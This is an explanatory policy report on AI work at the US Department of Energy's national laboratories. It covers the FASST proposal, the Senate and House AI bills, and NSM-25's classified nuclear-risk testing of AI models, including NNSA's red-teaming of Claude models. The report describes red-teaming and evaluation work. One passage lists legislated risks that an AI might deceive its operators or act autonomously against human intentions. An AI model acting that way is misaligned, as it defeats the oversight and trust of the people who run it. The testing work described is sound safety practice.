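# Artificial Intelligence Programs at the US National Laboratories from Biden to Trump

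## What are the national laboratories, and what would it mean for their AI work to survive a new president?

The national laboratories are 17 research institutions that the US Department of Energy (DOE) owns and funds. Their staff design the country's nuclear weapons, run particle accelerators and X-ray sources that outside scientists use, and operate several of the world's fastest supercomputers. The Biden and Trump administrations both turned to the laboratories when they wanted the government to do more with artificial intelligence, because the laboratories had these computers and people who knew how to use them. Under President Joe Biden, DOE proposed a laboratory AI initiative called FASST in 2024 and took on testing AI models for nuclear risk. Under President Donald Trump, the department began the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up science with AI, in November 2025.

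The laboratories vary widely in size. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a study for the research staff of Congress, lists $38.7 million of federally funded research at Ames Laboratory in Iowa and $4.6 billion at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico and California in fiscal year 2024, which ran from October 2023 through September 2024. Helena Fu, then head of DOE's emerging-technology office, told a September 2024 Senate hearing that the laboratories together had a scientific workforce of 40,000 (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, *The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research*, 2025).

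### Government ownership and contractor operation

The division between owner and operator goes back to the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. Gallo writes that officials at the time thought the federal government was too inflexible to recruit and keep scientists. The government therefore owned the sites and hired contractors to run them. The Department of Energy's *2024 corporate overview* (2024) credits this arrangement with much of the laboratories' lasting vitality.

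DOE usually hires a university, company or nonprofit to manage a laboratory and employ its staff under a management and operating contract. DOE sets the mission and pays the costs. The University of California runs Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a Honeywell subsidiary runs Sandia, and a partnership named UT-Battelle runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. A computer scientist at Oak Ridge therefore works for UT-Battelle and is not a civil servant, so many federal restrictions on pay and hiring do not apply. In a list from the laboratory directors' council (NLDC 2021), the exception is the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which the government operates itself.

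The other 16 are federally funded research and development centers, or FFRDCs. Federal procurement rules reserve this status for contractor-run institutions that meet a special long-term research need better than an agency's own staff or ordinary contractors could. An FFRDC may see government and supplier data that a normal contractor may not, including sensitive and proprietary data. In return, it must avoid conflicts of interest and may not use its privileged access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts. These terms suit tasks such as using classified knowledge to examine a company's unreleased AI model.

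The contracts run for up to five years, and DOE can renew them for up to five more at a time. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has operated under the same contract since 1964. DOE can also put a contract out to competition, as it did at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where health and safety failures led it to choose a new operator in 2018. The University of California was part of both the outgoing and incoming management teams. DOE's *Office of Laboratory Policy* lists the ability to replace a contractor without wholesale disruption of the laboratory as an advantage of the model. But DOE estimated in 2009 that a competition cost each bidder $3 million to $5 million and took about 18 months of staff time, so a president who wanted new operators across the system would spend a good part of a term getting them.

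The contractors still aren't free to choose their own work. DOE posts federal employees in a field office at each laboratory to supervise its daily operations. In 2013 three think tanks with different politics, including the Heritage Foundation and the Center for American Progress, jointly complained that DOE was preapproving and double-checking decisions that belonged to research teams. The contractors' financial stake is modest, with fees averaging less than 3.5 percent of annual operating costs, and less than 1 percent at the laboratories that do mainly basic science.

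DOE steers the laboratories mainly through money, which it gives program by program, so an administration can favor computing at a laboratory whose total budget it wants to cut. Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, had $652.6 million from DOE's science budget in fiscal year 2025, according to the department's *Funding by Appropriation by Site*. Of that, $226.0 million came from Advanced Scientific Computing Research, which funds the civilian supercomputers and much of the AI research. For fiscal year 2026, the Trump administration asked Congress to cut Argonne's total to $587.1 million but raise the computing portion to $233.1 million.

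### The Office of Science and the weapons laboratories

Ten of the 17 laboratories, including Argonne, Oak Ridge and Berkeley, belong to DOE's Office of Science, which funds basic research in fields such as physics, materials, biology and computing. Much of their equipment is open to researchers from universities and companies.

Los Alamos, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which Congress set up inside DOE in 2000, partly out of concern about security in the weapons complex. The remaining four answer to DOE's energy and cleanup offices. NNSA is "semi-autonomous," meaning that it has its own Senate-confirmed administrator and the law limits what the Secretary of Energy and other DOE officials can direct it to do. It has around 2,000 federal staff, a number Congress caps, and oversees laboratories,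 factories and a test site with a total workforce of more than 57,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2024).

Los Alamos and Livermore historically designed the nuclear explosive in every US warhead, and Sandia designed the nonnuclear parts that arm and fire it. NNSA also works to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and to counter nuclear terrorism. Its staff therefore know, in classified detail, what someone would need to learn to build a bomb. Evaluators need that knowledge to judge whether an AI model's answers are dangerous.

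The weapons side also gets much more money. By Gallo's figures, the three NNSA laboratories accounted for about $10.7 billion of the $21.3 billion in federally funded research at DOE's 16 FFRDCs in fiscal year 2024. For fiscal year 2026, Congress gave NNSA $25.4 billion and the Office of Science $8.25 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies Appropriations* (2026).

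### What a president can change alone

A new president can sign executive orders and memoranda on the first day and revoke a predecessor's. Such orders can stop work already under way. In May 2025, for example, Trump used an executive order to halt an NNSA program to dilute and dispose of surplus weapons plutonium.

Headquarters offices are nearly as easy to change, and DOE has changed its AI offices often. In September 2019, during Trump's first term, Energy Secretary Rick Perry created an Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office, which DOE's *Secretary Perry Stands Up Office for Artificial Intelligence and Technology* (2019) calls a "coordinating hub". It began with nine people on loan, according to FedScoop's *DOE creates an AI office to capitalize on the technology's 'Golden Age'*. In December 2023 DOE opened an Office of Critical and Emerging Technology, which Biden's executive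 order on AI had required. *DOE Launches Critical and Emerging Technology Office* (Taylor, 2023) describes its job as coordinating laboratory research in AI, biotechnology, quantum computing and semiconductors. In November 2025 the second Trump administration renamed that office the Office of Strategy and Technology Roadmaps and created a separate Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, according to FYI, a science policy news service.

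These offices coordinated work that the laboratories were doing with other offices' money, so their creation or closure is weak evidence of what happened to the work itself. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service still could not determine whether the newest of them would take over any of the AI funding and activities of Advanced Scientific Computing Research. DOE has also renamed the National Renewable Energy Laboratory in Colorado the National Laboratory of the Rockies.

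Each year the president also sends Congress a budget request, which shows what the administration wants but does not provide any money. NNSA requested $32.80 billion for fiscal year 2027, over $7 billion more than Congress had provided for the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026).

### What takes an act of Congress

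Congress passes authorization laws, which create programs or permit spending on them, and appropriations laws, which provide the money. NNSA's authorizations come in the annual defense authorization act, and its appropriations come in the annual energy and water appropriations act, which funds nearly all of DOE. The explanatory statement that accompanies an appropriations act contains more detailed instructions for spending the money, and Congress sometimes gives that statement the force of law.

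Congress can authorize a program without appropriating money for it. The energy and water act also funds the dams and harbors of the US Army Corps of Engineers, and many Corps projects have gone years without federal funds after Congress authorized them. Administrations also announce programs that no statute mentions and pay for them from broad existing accounts, as far as the terms of those accounts allow.

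Congress can also take money back. Its 2025 budget reconciliation law rescinded the unspent balances of several energy programs it had funded in 2022. A lapse in appropriations affects the laboratories within weeks. During the October 2025 lapse, NNSA furloughed 1,400 workers, which it had never done in earlier shutdowns, and laboratories sent people home, according to Defense Daily's *House Dems “Urgently Demand” End To Furloughs As Labs Send Workers Home*.

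### Laboratory AI before 2024

The laboratories came to AI through scientific computing, which they had done since the Manhattan Project. Their main computing effort of the 2010s and early 2020s was the exascale program, which aimed to build machines that could perform a billion billion calculations per second. *AI for Science Town Halls* (Nichols, 2019) traces the program to open planning meetings in 2007, which led to more than ten workshops and eventually to a funded initiative. Oak Ridge's Frontier became the world's first exascale computer in 2022, and Argonne's Aurora followed.

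The third machine, El Capitan, was ordered for Livermore during Trump's first administration and arrived under Biden. NNSA signed the $600 million contract in 2019, according to the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence & Technology Office*. Shaun Gleason of Oak Ridge told senators in September 2024 that the machine would be running later that year.

By 2019 laboratory managers wanted a successor to exascale, and they used the same method to get one. Argonne, Oak Ridge and Berkeley held four town hall meetings between July and October of that year. The organizers counted more than 1,000 scientists and engineers; the Department of Energy's advisory committee on scientific computing, ASCAC (2020), put attendance above 1,300, from all 17 laboratories, 39 companies and over 90 universities. The meetings led to the department's 16-chapter report, *AI for Science* (2020). *AI for Science*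 uses its title phrase to mean methods that build models from data and then apply them, alone or alongside simulation, to scientific research.

Two of their proposals recur in later laboratory plans. One was the surrogate model, a neural network trained to approximate the results of a slow physics simulation, in some cases orders of magnitude faster. The other was the "self-driving" laboratory, in which software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. Trump's appointees knew of the effort and encouraged it. Perry opened his AI office while the meetings were under way, and Paul Dabbar, DOE's under secretary for science, spoke at the last of them, according to the agenda on ORAU's *Artificial Intelligence for Science Town Hall Meeting* page.

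Under Biden the laboratories held three more workshops in 2022 and published the Department of Energy's *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security* (2023). Its six "AI approaches" included surrogate models and robotic laboratories, so the technical program had carried over. The report also added foundation models, large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks.

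The role of national security had changed most. The three chairs of the 2019 meetings all came from Office of Science laboratories. In 2022 NNSA and the Office of Science guided the workshops jointly, and Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia each had a seat on the six-member program committee. ChatGPT gained 100 million users while the committee was compiling the report, and the committee argued that DOE should study the risks of such models as well as use them. It also warned that industry was drawing talent away from the laboratories and called for a "major and transformational initiative in AI".

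Both reports were unfunded plans written by people who stood to run any resulting programs, and Rick Stevens of Argonne helped lead both. The reports are good evidence that the laboratories' own ambitions persisted from one administration to the next, but weak evidence that the laboratories could protect AI work from a hostile president, because neither Trump in his first term nor Biden opposed it.

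### Four things that can survive separately

Whether a program outlives a president depends on which part of it one examines, and four parts are worth keeping apart:

- Capacity is the staff and the machines.
- Money is what Congress has appropriated and DOE has spent, as opposed to what anyone has requested.
- Mandate is the legal instruction to do the work, whether in a statute or in a presidential order.
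- Name is the program's title.

Some are better evidence than others. A supercomputer runs for years whoever is in office, so its presence in 2026 is weak evidence that a 2024 policy is still in force. Renaming a program is easy and may not change the work. A new president can revoke a mandate made by memorandum but is bound by one in statute until Congress amends it. Funding is usually the best sign of commitment, but an appropriation for a broad account such as scientific computing does not show which projects within it gained or lost money.

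DOE's fossil fuel office shows how the four can change separately. The Biden administration renamed it the Office of Fossil Energy and Carbon Management. In November 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Hydrocarbons and Geothermal Energy Office and moved geothermal research into it. Its staff still study how to capture carbon dioxide, as a 2020 law instructs, and it still supports the National Energy Technology Laboratory. But its annual appropriation fell by a third, from $865 million to $580 million.

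## What was FASST, and why did it never become a funded program?

FASST (Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology) was the Biden administration's proposal to build large AI models for science and national security at DOE's laboratories. DOE announced it in May 2024 and still described it as "proposed" that December. A bill from two senators would have authorized $12 billion for it over five years, but a Senate committee removed the sum and the full Senate never voted on the bill. Congress then funded DOE for 2025 largely by repeating a budget it had passed before DOE announced FASST.

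### The laboratories' case

FASST followed from workshops the laboratories held in 2019 and 2022. Stevens made the case for it in *Frontier AI for Science Security and Technology*, a slide deck dated May 29, 2024. He argued that the United States clearly led in commercial AI but that the government was spending too little on advanced AI that was neither commercial nor military. In his view, the government had concentrated on limiting AI's risks when it should also have been investing to gain an advantage. He also argued that companies would not meet DOE's scientific and security needs by themselves, and that DOE already had the supercomputers, experimental facilities and data.

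Stevens also argued that a government that wants to regulate AI needs experts who understand the technology and don't depend on the companies it regulates. He proposed DOE as a "trusted neutral party" that could supply them.

Much of the deck was about scale. Stevens compared AI for science to nuclear and particle physics, where researchers depend on very large shared machines. He showed that companies had overtaken universities as the source of most significant machine-learning systems, and listed the 327 people who worked on Meta's Llama 3 model. He also sketched 11 foundation models that DOE could build, on subjects such as materials, the electric grid, nuclear security and carbon management.

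Stevens worked at a laboratory that stood to receive some of the money, which is some reason to doubt his claim that no other agency was as well placed to lead. His point about equipment is easier to check. DOE owned the world's two fastest public supercomputers at the time, according to its *Request for Information on Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology* (2024).

### The announcement

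Deputy Energy Secretary David Turk announced FASST on May 7, 2024, at an AI exposition in Washington. According to Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative*, Turk asked the audience to imagine a model like ChatGPT that spoke physics and chemistry instead of English. Helena Fu, whose Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies ran the initiative, said it would take on problems that companies would not or could not invest in. As a proof of concept, DOE pointed to a battery material that needs 70 percent less lithium, which it and Microsoft had already designed with help from AI.

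The proposed budget was small for such a plan. Divyansh Kaushik, a technology policy specialist then at the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies, told Axios that FASST was arguably the Biden administration's most important AI initiative so far. But he saw the $455 million in the president's budget request as a starting point and thought the work would need tens of billions of dollars over five years. At $455 million a year, the five-year total would be about $2.3 billion. A former congressional staffer said the laboratories had discussed sums in the tens of billions when they briefed Congress the year before.

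### The four pillars

The Department of Energy (DOE) released a roadmap on July 16, 2024, and said in *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that it aimed to build "the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems" with universities and companies. On September 12, it published a request for information, which asked the public for advice by November 11. The questions were organized around four "pillars": data, computing, models and applications.

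Under the data pillar, DOE would have assembled its scientific data, both classified and unclassified, in a form that developers could use to train models. The department called such data "AI-ready." In his notes on the plan, Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, followed the term with "whatever that means." Shaun Gleason of Oak Ridge later told senators that someone has to organize the data, and in some cases label it, before a model can learn from it. He called this the most important part of the work, though not the most exciting. DOE had done something similar on a small scale when it digitized millions of pages of environmental reviews so that developers could build tools to speed up permits. Government agencies, companies and outside scientists would have used the collection, though presumably only people with clearances could have seen the classified part.

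Under the computing pillar, DOE planned to work with industry, as it had in the exascale program, to develop a new generation of supercomputers that were better suited to AI and used less energy. The department asked how to make smaller companies and newer research teams more aware that they could apply for time on its machines, and how to divide that time when a single large model might need a great deal of it.

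The models pillar, "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI Models and Systems," was mostly about building models. Stevens's diagram showed one family of foundation models for open science and another for national security, both trained on the exascale computers of the Office of Science and NNSA. DOE had not decided whether to let anyone download the scientific models, and it asked how to weigh the benefits to researchers against the security risks.

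The applications pillar covered adapting these general models to particular jobs. DOE's examples included finding battery materials, running electric grids and advancing fusion energy. Axios named modernizing the nuclear stockpile as one possible early use. The users would have been laboratory scientists, weapons designers and companies partnering with them.

The Department of Energy committed to very little on safety under FASST. It wrote that FASST would provide insight into how AI systems behave at scale and would promote safety, security, trustworthiness and privacy, but it did not name a test that a model had to pass, or a deadline. The most concrete passage was a question in the September notice about what should inform the department's "ongoing AI red-teaming and safety tests" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. (Red-teaming means having experts try to make a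 system fail or produce harmful output.) NNSA was already running these tests, and Fu told senators that it had begun evaluating models before Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, so the work did not depend on FASST being funded.

The public replies came from both industry and safety advocates. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, ranked FASST among the government's most significant efforts on AI. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology (FASST) Initiative* (2024) answered only the questions on open release and red-teaming.

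### The Department of Energy AI Act

Joe Manchin of West Virginia, who chaired the Senate energy committee, and Lisa Murkowski, a Republican from Alaska, introduced a bill to authorize FASST on July 10, 2024. The U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), or S. 4664, would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for the five years after enactment, $12 billion in all. It would not have appropriated any money, although Utility Dive, a trade publication, described the $2.4 billion as an annual appropriation.

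DOE could already do AI research without the bill. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021 had created a DOE AI research program and authorized $200 million for its first year, rising to $262.16 million for fiscal year 2025, according to PolicyRisk, which summarizes federal statutes. S. 4664 would have raised the authorized level about ninefold.

The bill would also have required DOE to set up FASST within 180 days and develop "best-in-class" foundation models within three years. It defined frontier AI to include models with more than a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. This was ambitious but not out of reach for the laboratories, since Oak Ridge had worked with Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD on software that could train a model of that size on its Frontier supercomputer.

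DOE would have held a competition among the laboratories to host at least eight AI research centers. Each center would have received at least $30 million a year for five to seven years, under a director employed by the host laboratory. Eight centers at that minimum would have cost $240 million a year, a tenth of the authorized total. The bill would have reserved at least another tenth for education and training, and required DOE to hire and train at least 500 new researchers. DOE could have decided how to divide the rest among computers, data and models.

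S. 4664 would have required a program to "evaluate and mitigate" the safety and security risks of AI, in consultation with defense, intelligence, homeland security and commerce officials. DOE would have had to draw up a taxonomy covering at least seven risks. Several involved misuse, such as helping someone to produce nuclear weapons information or malware. Two others were that the AI itself might deceive its operators or act autonomously in ways that conflict with human intentions. The bill did not require companies to hand over their models. AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, classes the bill as applying mainly to government.

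Axios (2024) reported that the bill would also have authorized Fu's office. If it had passed, the next president would have needed an act of Congress to abolish the office or repeal the requirement for the eight centers.

### The September 2024 hearing

Manchin's Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources held a hearing on the bill on September 12, the day DOE published its request for information. The hearing also covered quantum computing and cybersecurity. None of the three witnesses, Fu, Gleason and Kaushik, opposed FASST, so the hearing record shows the senators' concerns better than it shows the strongest case against the program.

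Manchin's main argument was competition with China. He presented the committee with a chart of countries' shares of high-quality research papers, on which China had 37 percent in artificial intelligence and the United States 13 percent, as evidence of how far behind the United States was. Kaushik agreed that China was a serious rival, but said that counts of papers capture basic research and that American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic were "undisputedly in the lead" in the capabilities of their models. The chart supports more spending on research, but it doesn't show that DOE needed to build its own frontier models.

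Fu made a better argument for that in reply to Senator Angus King of Maine. King had asked ChatGPT for a poem about the committee, and the poem included a senator from Texas, which had no member on it. Fu said that commercial models learn from whatever people have put on the internet, whereas FASST would train on scientific data from sources that DOE could trust. This would matter for systems like the electric grid, where a wrong answer could cause a blackout. But Stevens's diagram from May included news, law and general text in the training data alongside scientific measurements. Either the plan had changed by September or Fu was simplifying it.

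Supporters also argued that the government should use the staff and machines it already had at the laboratories. Manchin said the country did not need to "start from scratch," because taxpayers had already paid for them. He submitted a letter of support from AMD, Arm, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel and Micron. These companies design or make chips and computers, so they had a commercial interest in a program that would buy more of them.

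Manchin himself asked whether Congress had given the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, money to duplicate what DOE could already do. Fu and Gleason answered that the agencies complemented each other. The foundation trains students and gives researchers broad access to computing, while DOE runs the largest machines and assembles big teams around particular problems. Fu added that DOE had kept an older supercomputer, Summit, running longer than planned so researchers in a foundation-led pilot program could use it.

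John Barrasso of Wyoming, the committee's senior Republican, spent most of his time on espionage. He cited a private firm's report that the Chinese Communist Party had targeted more than 160 Chinese nationals working at Los Alamos between 1987 and 2021, and he accused DOE of hiding a study of its own counterintelligence failures. Fu said that DOE screened foreign visitors and restricted what they could work on. Barrasso praised the laboratories' role in computing but wanted tighter security. FASST would have made the issue more pressing. In May, Kaushik had warned that an adversary with access to a model trained on classified data might be able to extract that data.

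Several senators asked about electricity. Gleason said that many forecasters expected AI data centers to approach 10 percent of US energy demand by 2030, and Manchin feared that power plants were closing faster than companies could replace them. These concerns applied to the whole AI industry, and one of FASST's stated aims was to develop more efficient computers.

Staffing was probably the hardest practical problem. Gleason said Oak Ridge lost many specialists to American companies, and Fu acknowledged that companies paid "quite a lot more" than the laboratories. Both said people stayed for the mission and the equipment. S. 4664 would have paid for training and required 500 new researchers, but it had no plan to match industry salaries.

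### The House bill and the Senate substitute

Six days after the hearing, Representatives Brandon Williams, a New York Republican, and Suzanne Bonamici, an Oregon Democrat, introduced H.R. 9671, the *Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024). It was the closest thing S. 4664 had to a companion bill, but its annual authorization of $300 million was an eighth of the Senate figure and only about 14 percent above what existing law authorized for 2025. The total for fiscal years 2025 through 2030 was $1.8 billion.

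The House bill did not mention FASST. Its sponsors proposed to rewrite the existing research program to include at least one test site for energy-efficient AI computing and at least two research institutes, instead of the Senate's eight centers. The bill still had much in common with S. 4664, including work on training data, a taxonomy of risks and a strategic plan based on the laboratories' 2023 report.

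On November 21, about two weeks after Trump won the presidential election, Manchin's committee sent S. 4664 to the full Senate with a substitute text. The version the Senate printed that day strikes out the $2.4 billion authorization, the $30 million minimum for each center and the share reserved for training, while keeping the eight centers and the 500 researchers. DOE would have been legally required to open the centers and hire the researchers, but the bill no longer included a sum to pay for them.

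The committee also added requirements that at least one center work on applied energy and that DOE consider geographic diversity when choosing the hosts. The list of risks grew to nine, with new entries for unforeseen dangers and AI systems' vulnerability to hackers. A new section on the kind of threat Barrasso had described would have required DOE's intelligence office to assess the risk from certain foreign visitors to the laboratories and advise the laboratories on it. That section was the only part of the U.S. Senate substitute with its own authorization of money, "such sums as may be necessary" through 2032.

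The committee filed no written report, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), so it left no formal explanation for dropping the sums. Congress can still appropriate money to a program whose authorization has no dollar figure, but the change removed the bill's clearest statement of how large FASST should be.

### No vote and no money by name

The Senate placed S. 4664 on its calendar but did not vote on it, so the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in early January 2025. The House bill lapsed too, and AGORA lists both as defunct.

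The energy and water spending bills for fiscal year 2025 also failed to become law. The House appropriations committee approved its bill on July 9, 2024, the day before Manchin and Murkowski introduced S. 4664, and the Senate committee reported its version on August 1. On March 15, 2025, Trump signed a full-year continuing resolution, a law that carries the previous year's funding forward. It kept nearly all DOE programs at their 2024 levels, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2025). The Office of Science did not get the $343 million increase over 2024 that Biden had requested.

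Congress almost certainly never appropriated money to FASST by name. The 2024 appropriations became law on March 9, 2024, two months before Turk's announcement, and the 2025 law mostly repeated them. The appropriations committees may have recommended money for FASST in the reports that accompanied their 2025 bills, but those recommendations had no effect once the bills failed. The laboratories continued to do AI research with money from existing accounts.

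There is little sign that anyone in Congress set out to stop FASST. Both authorization bills had sponsors from both parties, and the hearing was friendly. Bad timing explains much of the failure, since DOE announced the initiative in an election year and the Senate bill left committee with only about six weeks left in that Congress. The two chambers also disagreed widely about the cost. Trump signed the flat budget, but the bill to authorize FASST had lapsed before he took office. FASST's failure is therefore weak evidence about whether the laboratories can protect a program from a president who opposes it.

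DOE kept collecting advice about FASST in the meantime. It cited "overwhelming public interest" and reopened the comment period in its *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI for Science* (2024), which Fu signed on December 9. The new deadline was February 17, 2025, four weeks after Trump's inauguration.

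## What AI model testing did the 2024 national security memorandum give the laboratories?

President Biden's national security memorandum on AI, known as NSM-25, put DOE in charge of testing AI models for nuclear and radiological risk. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Biden signed the memorandum on October 24, 2024, and told DOE to act mainly through NNSA. According to Helena Fu's account to the Senate, NNSA had already been evaluating models for at least a year. The memorandum added a presidential instruction and set deadlines for DOE's testing, all of which fell after Trump took office. Trump rescinded the memorandum in June 2026.

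### Why some of the testing is secret

To judge whether a model's answer about nuclear weapons is dangerous, an evaluator has to know whether it is correct and whether it would help someone build a bomb. Much of nuclear physics is in textbooks, so a long technical answer may be harmless, while a short one may be dangerous if it reveals something the government has kept secret for decades. An evaluator who doesn't know the secret information can't reliably tell which answers are dangerous.

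Nuclear secrets also have their own legal category, Restricted Data, which the U.S. Department of Energy traces to the Atomic Energy Act that President Harry Truman signed on August 1, 1946. Only people with the right clearance and a need to know may see this information. A list of dangerous questions with the correct answers could therefore be classified, and so could a tester's notes on which of a model's answers were correct. The practical solution is to have cleared staff question a copy of the model on a classified computer system.

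AI companies can't easily do this themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in August 2025 that the sensitivity of nuclear weapons information made the risk hard for a private company to evaluate alone. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI developers, says it is inherently difficult to determine whether such models could substantially increase nuclear risks. The relevant secrets include site security as well as bomb design. The Forum points out that protecting nuclear sites depends partly on keeping attackers from learning how particular sites guard their material.

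The secrecy may also have slowed outside research. *AI and Nuclear Security Governance* (2025), from VCDNP, a disarmament research center in Vienna, finds that AI developers have discussed nuclear weapons less than biological ones. It suggests that people may think they can't make progress without nuclear expertise and access to classified information.

Some testing can still be unclassified. For example, evaluators can use public information to check whether a model refuses a plainly dangerous request or how well it answers university-level questions about nuclear engineering.

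### Testing before the memorandum

Biden had already ordered DOE to build tools for testing AI. His executive order on AI of October 30, 2023, gave the Secretary of Energy 270 days, until July 26, 2024, to develop a plan for evaluation tools and testbeds (facilities for running trials) and carry it out as far as funding allowed. At a minimum, the tools had to cover AI outputs that might represent nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, infrastructure or energy-security threats. DOE also had to develop "guardrails" to reduce those risks. These instructions did not mention classified testing or put DOE in charge of testing AI for nuclear risks for the whole government.

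NNSA was also planning for the long term before NSM-25. DOE's March 2024 budget request to Congress sought more money for counterterrorism work that included red-teaming "a wide range of open-source and industry" AI systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*. In its September 2024 five-year plan, *Prevent, Counter, and Respond* (2024), NNSA promised a repeatable framework for assessing how AI "could advance a nuclear capability." It requested $512.3 million for counterterrorism and counterproliferation in fiscal year 2025, up from $483.9 million the year before. That program covers much other work against nuclear terrorism, and the plan has no separate figure for AI.

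The first publicly known test of a named company's model began in April 2024, when NNSA started red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Axios reported the test that November in *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. NNSA wanted to know whether people could misuse the model, for example to develop weapons. Its specialists worked in a top secret environment, and Anthropic believed this was the first time a frontier model had been used in one. The pilot later added Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June, and was due to run through February 2025, a month into the next administration.

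Anthropic disclosed which models NNSA was testing, when the pilot began and how secret the setting was, but not the findings. It told Axios that it planned to share those with scientific laboratories and other organizations so that they could do their own testing. Neither the Axios report nor Anthropic's later account gives the number of testers, the questions they asked or the standard by which they judged an answer dangerous. Both also omit whether Anthropic changed either model because of the findings. After a year of testing, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs at a classification level that the company's staff could see, and Anthropic used the list to build a filter for nuclear conversations.

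The pilot is therefore good evidence that NNSA could test a commercial model on a classified system, but the public learned almost nothing from it about how dangerous the models were. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publicize it. A week earlier the company had launched a partnership with Palantir and Amazon Web Services to offer Claude to US intelligence agencies, and those customers would want to know that it could run on top secret systems. But evidence that the pilot took place also comes from NNSA. Wendin Smith, who led the agency's counterterrorism work, said in a statement to Axios that its expertise was "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation."

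It is less clear how much of the testing the laboratories did. Anthropic credits "NNSA staff" with the red-teaming and mentions the national laboratories only as partners in building the filter. NNSA's *2024 Year in Review* (2024) describes a testing capability that combined the agency's knowledge of nuclear weapons, partnerships with companies and the laboratories' data science skills. The laboratories almost certainly contributed to NNSA's testing in general, but these accounts don't identify which laboratories or laboratory employees worked on Claude.

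### What NSM-25 required of DOE

The main assignment is in section 3.3 of the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Biden gave DOE 120 days to "seek to develop" the capability to test, rapidly and systematically, whether AI models could create or worsen nuclear and radiological risks. The wording was a little looser than in the parallel assignment on cyberattacks, which required the National Security Agency to develop the capability.

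DOE's testing system was supposed to have several parts:

- Facilities that could run classified and unclassified tests, including tests that used Restricted Data and secret information about threats.
- Automated tests, which DOE would update regularly.
- An interface through which people could red-team a model.
- Technical and legal arrangements for moving models into the facilities quickly and securely.

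Automated tests let evaluators compare many models on the same questions, while human testers can follow up on a suspicious answer. The legal arrangements matter because a company will want guarantees before it hands over a copy of its model, which is among its most valuable secrets. The system also had to handle the government's own models and open-weight models. Anyone can download open-weight models, so DOE would not need a developer's cooperation to test them.

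Within 180 days, DOE had to use this system to complete initial evaluations of a frontier model no more than 30 days after NNSA received it at the right classification level. Evaluators had to test each model largely unmodified and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (further training on selected material) or other changes that might improve its performance. A person who downloads or steals a model could make similar changes, so testing only the original might understate the danger. NSM-25 did not require any company to provide a model.

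DOE also had to send the president an assessment, through the national security adviser, within 270 days and at least once a year after that. Each one would summarize the findings of every nuclear or radiological evaluation from the previous 12 months and recommend whether the government needed to act on them, for instance to prevent the disclosure of Restricted Data. DOE also had to judge whether its own testing methods were adequate. Biden did not require a public version, so DOE could meet this requirement without outsiders learning of it.

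DOE, the Department of Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, had 210 days to develop a roadmap for future classified evaluations of chemical and biological weapons risks from AI models. They had to consider how many evaluations to do, which to do first and how to protect sensitive information. They also had to ensure that nobody would mistake the tests for weapons development. This is a more serious concern than when testing AI models for nuclear risks, because the United States openly maintains nuclear weapons but has joined treaties that ban biological and chemical ones. Within 270 days, DOE also had to start a pilot project to provide experts and facilities for the classified chemical and biological tests.

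These provisions assign the work to DOE and NNSA and do not mention the laboratories. Elsewhere in NSM-25, Biden named the laboratories in instructions to consider large-scale AI when planning new computing facilities and to support work on biosafety. To involve the laboratories in model testing, NNSA would have to direct them under their management and operating contracts. A later president could therefore cancel the assignment without changing those contracts, and NNSA could keep using the laboratories for testing without NSM-25.

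The U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024), released the day after Biden signed NSM-25, presents the memorandum as building on the FASST initiative and the department's longer record in AI.

### The division of labor with the AI Safety Institute

AISI, which the Trump administration renamed in June 2025, was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Under NSM-25, it became the government's main contact for companies that wanted their models tested before or after release. It also led unclassified testing before release for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models acting autonomously. Biden expressly excluded nuclear risk from AISI's work and assigned that risk to DOE.

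DOE had to share its results with AISI within 30 days of completing an evaluation, as far as classification rules allowed. If DOE found that a widely capable model could seriously harm public safety, AISI would be the main channel for telling the developer and recommending changes. The testing was voluntary, and Biden's instructions on it gave neither agency new power to stop a company from releasing a model.

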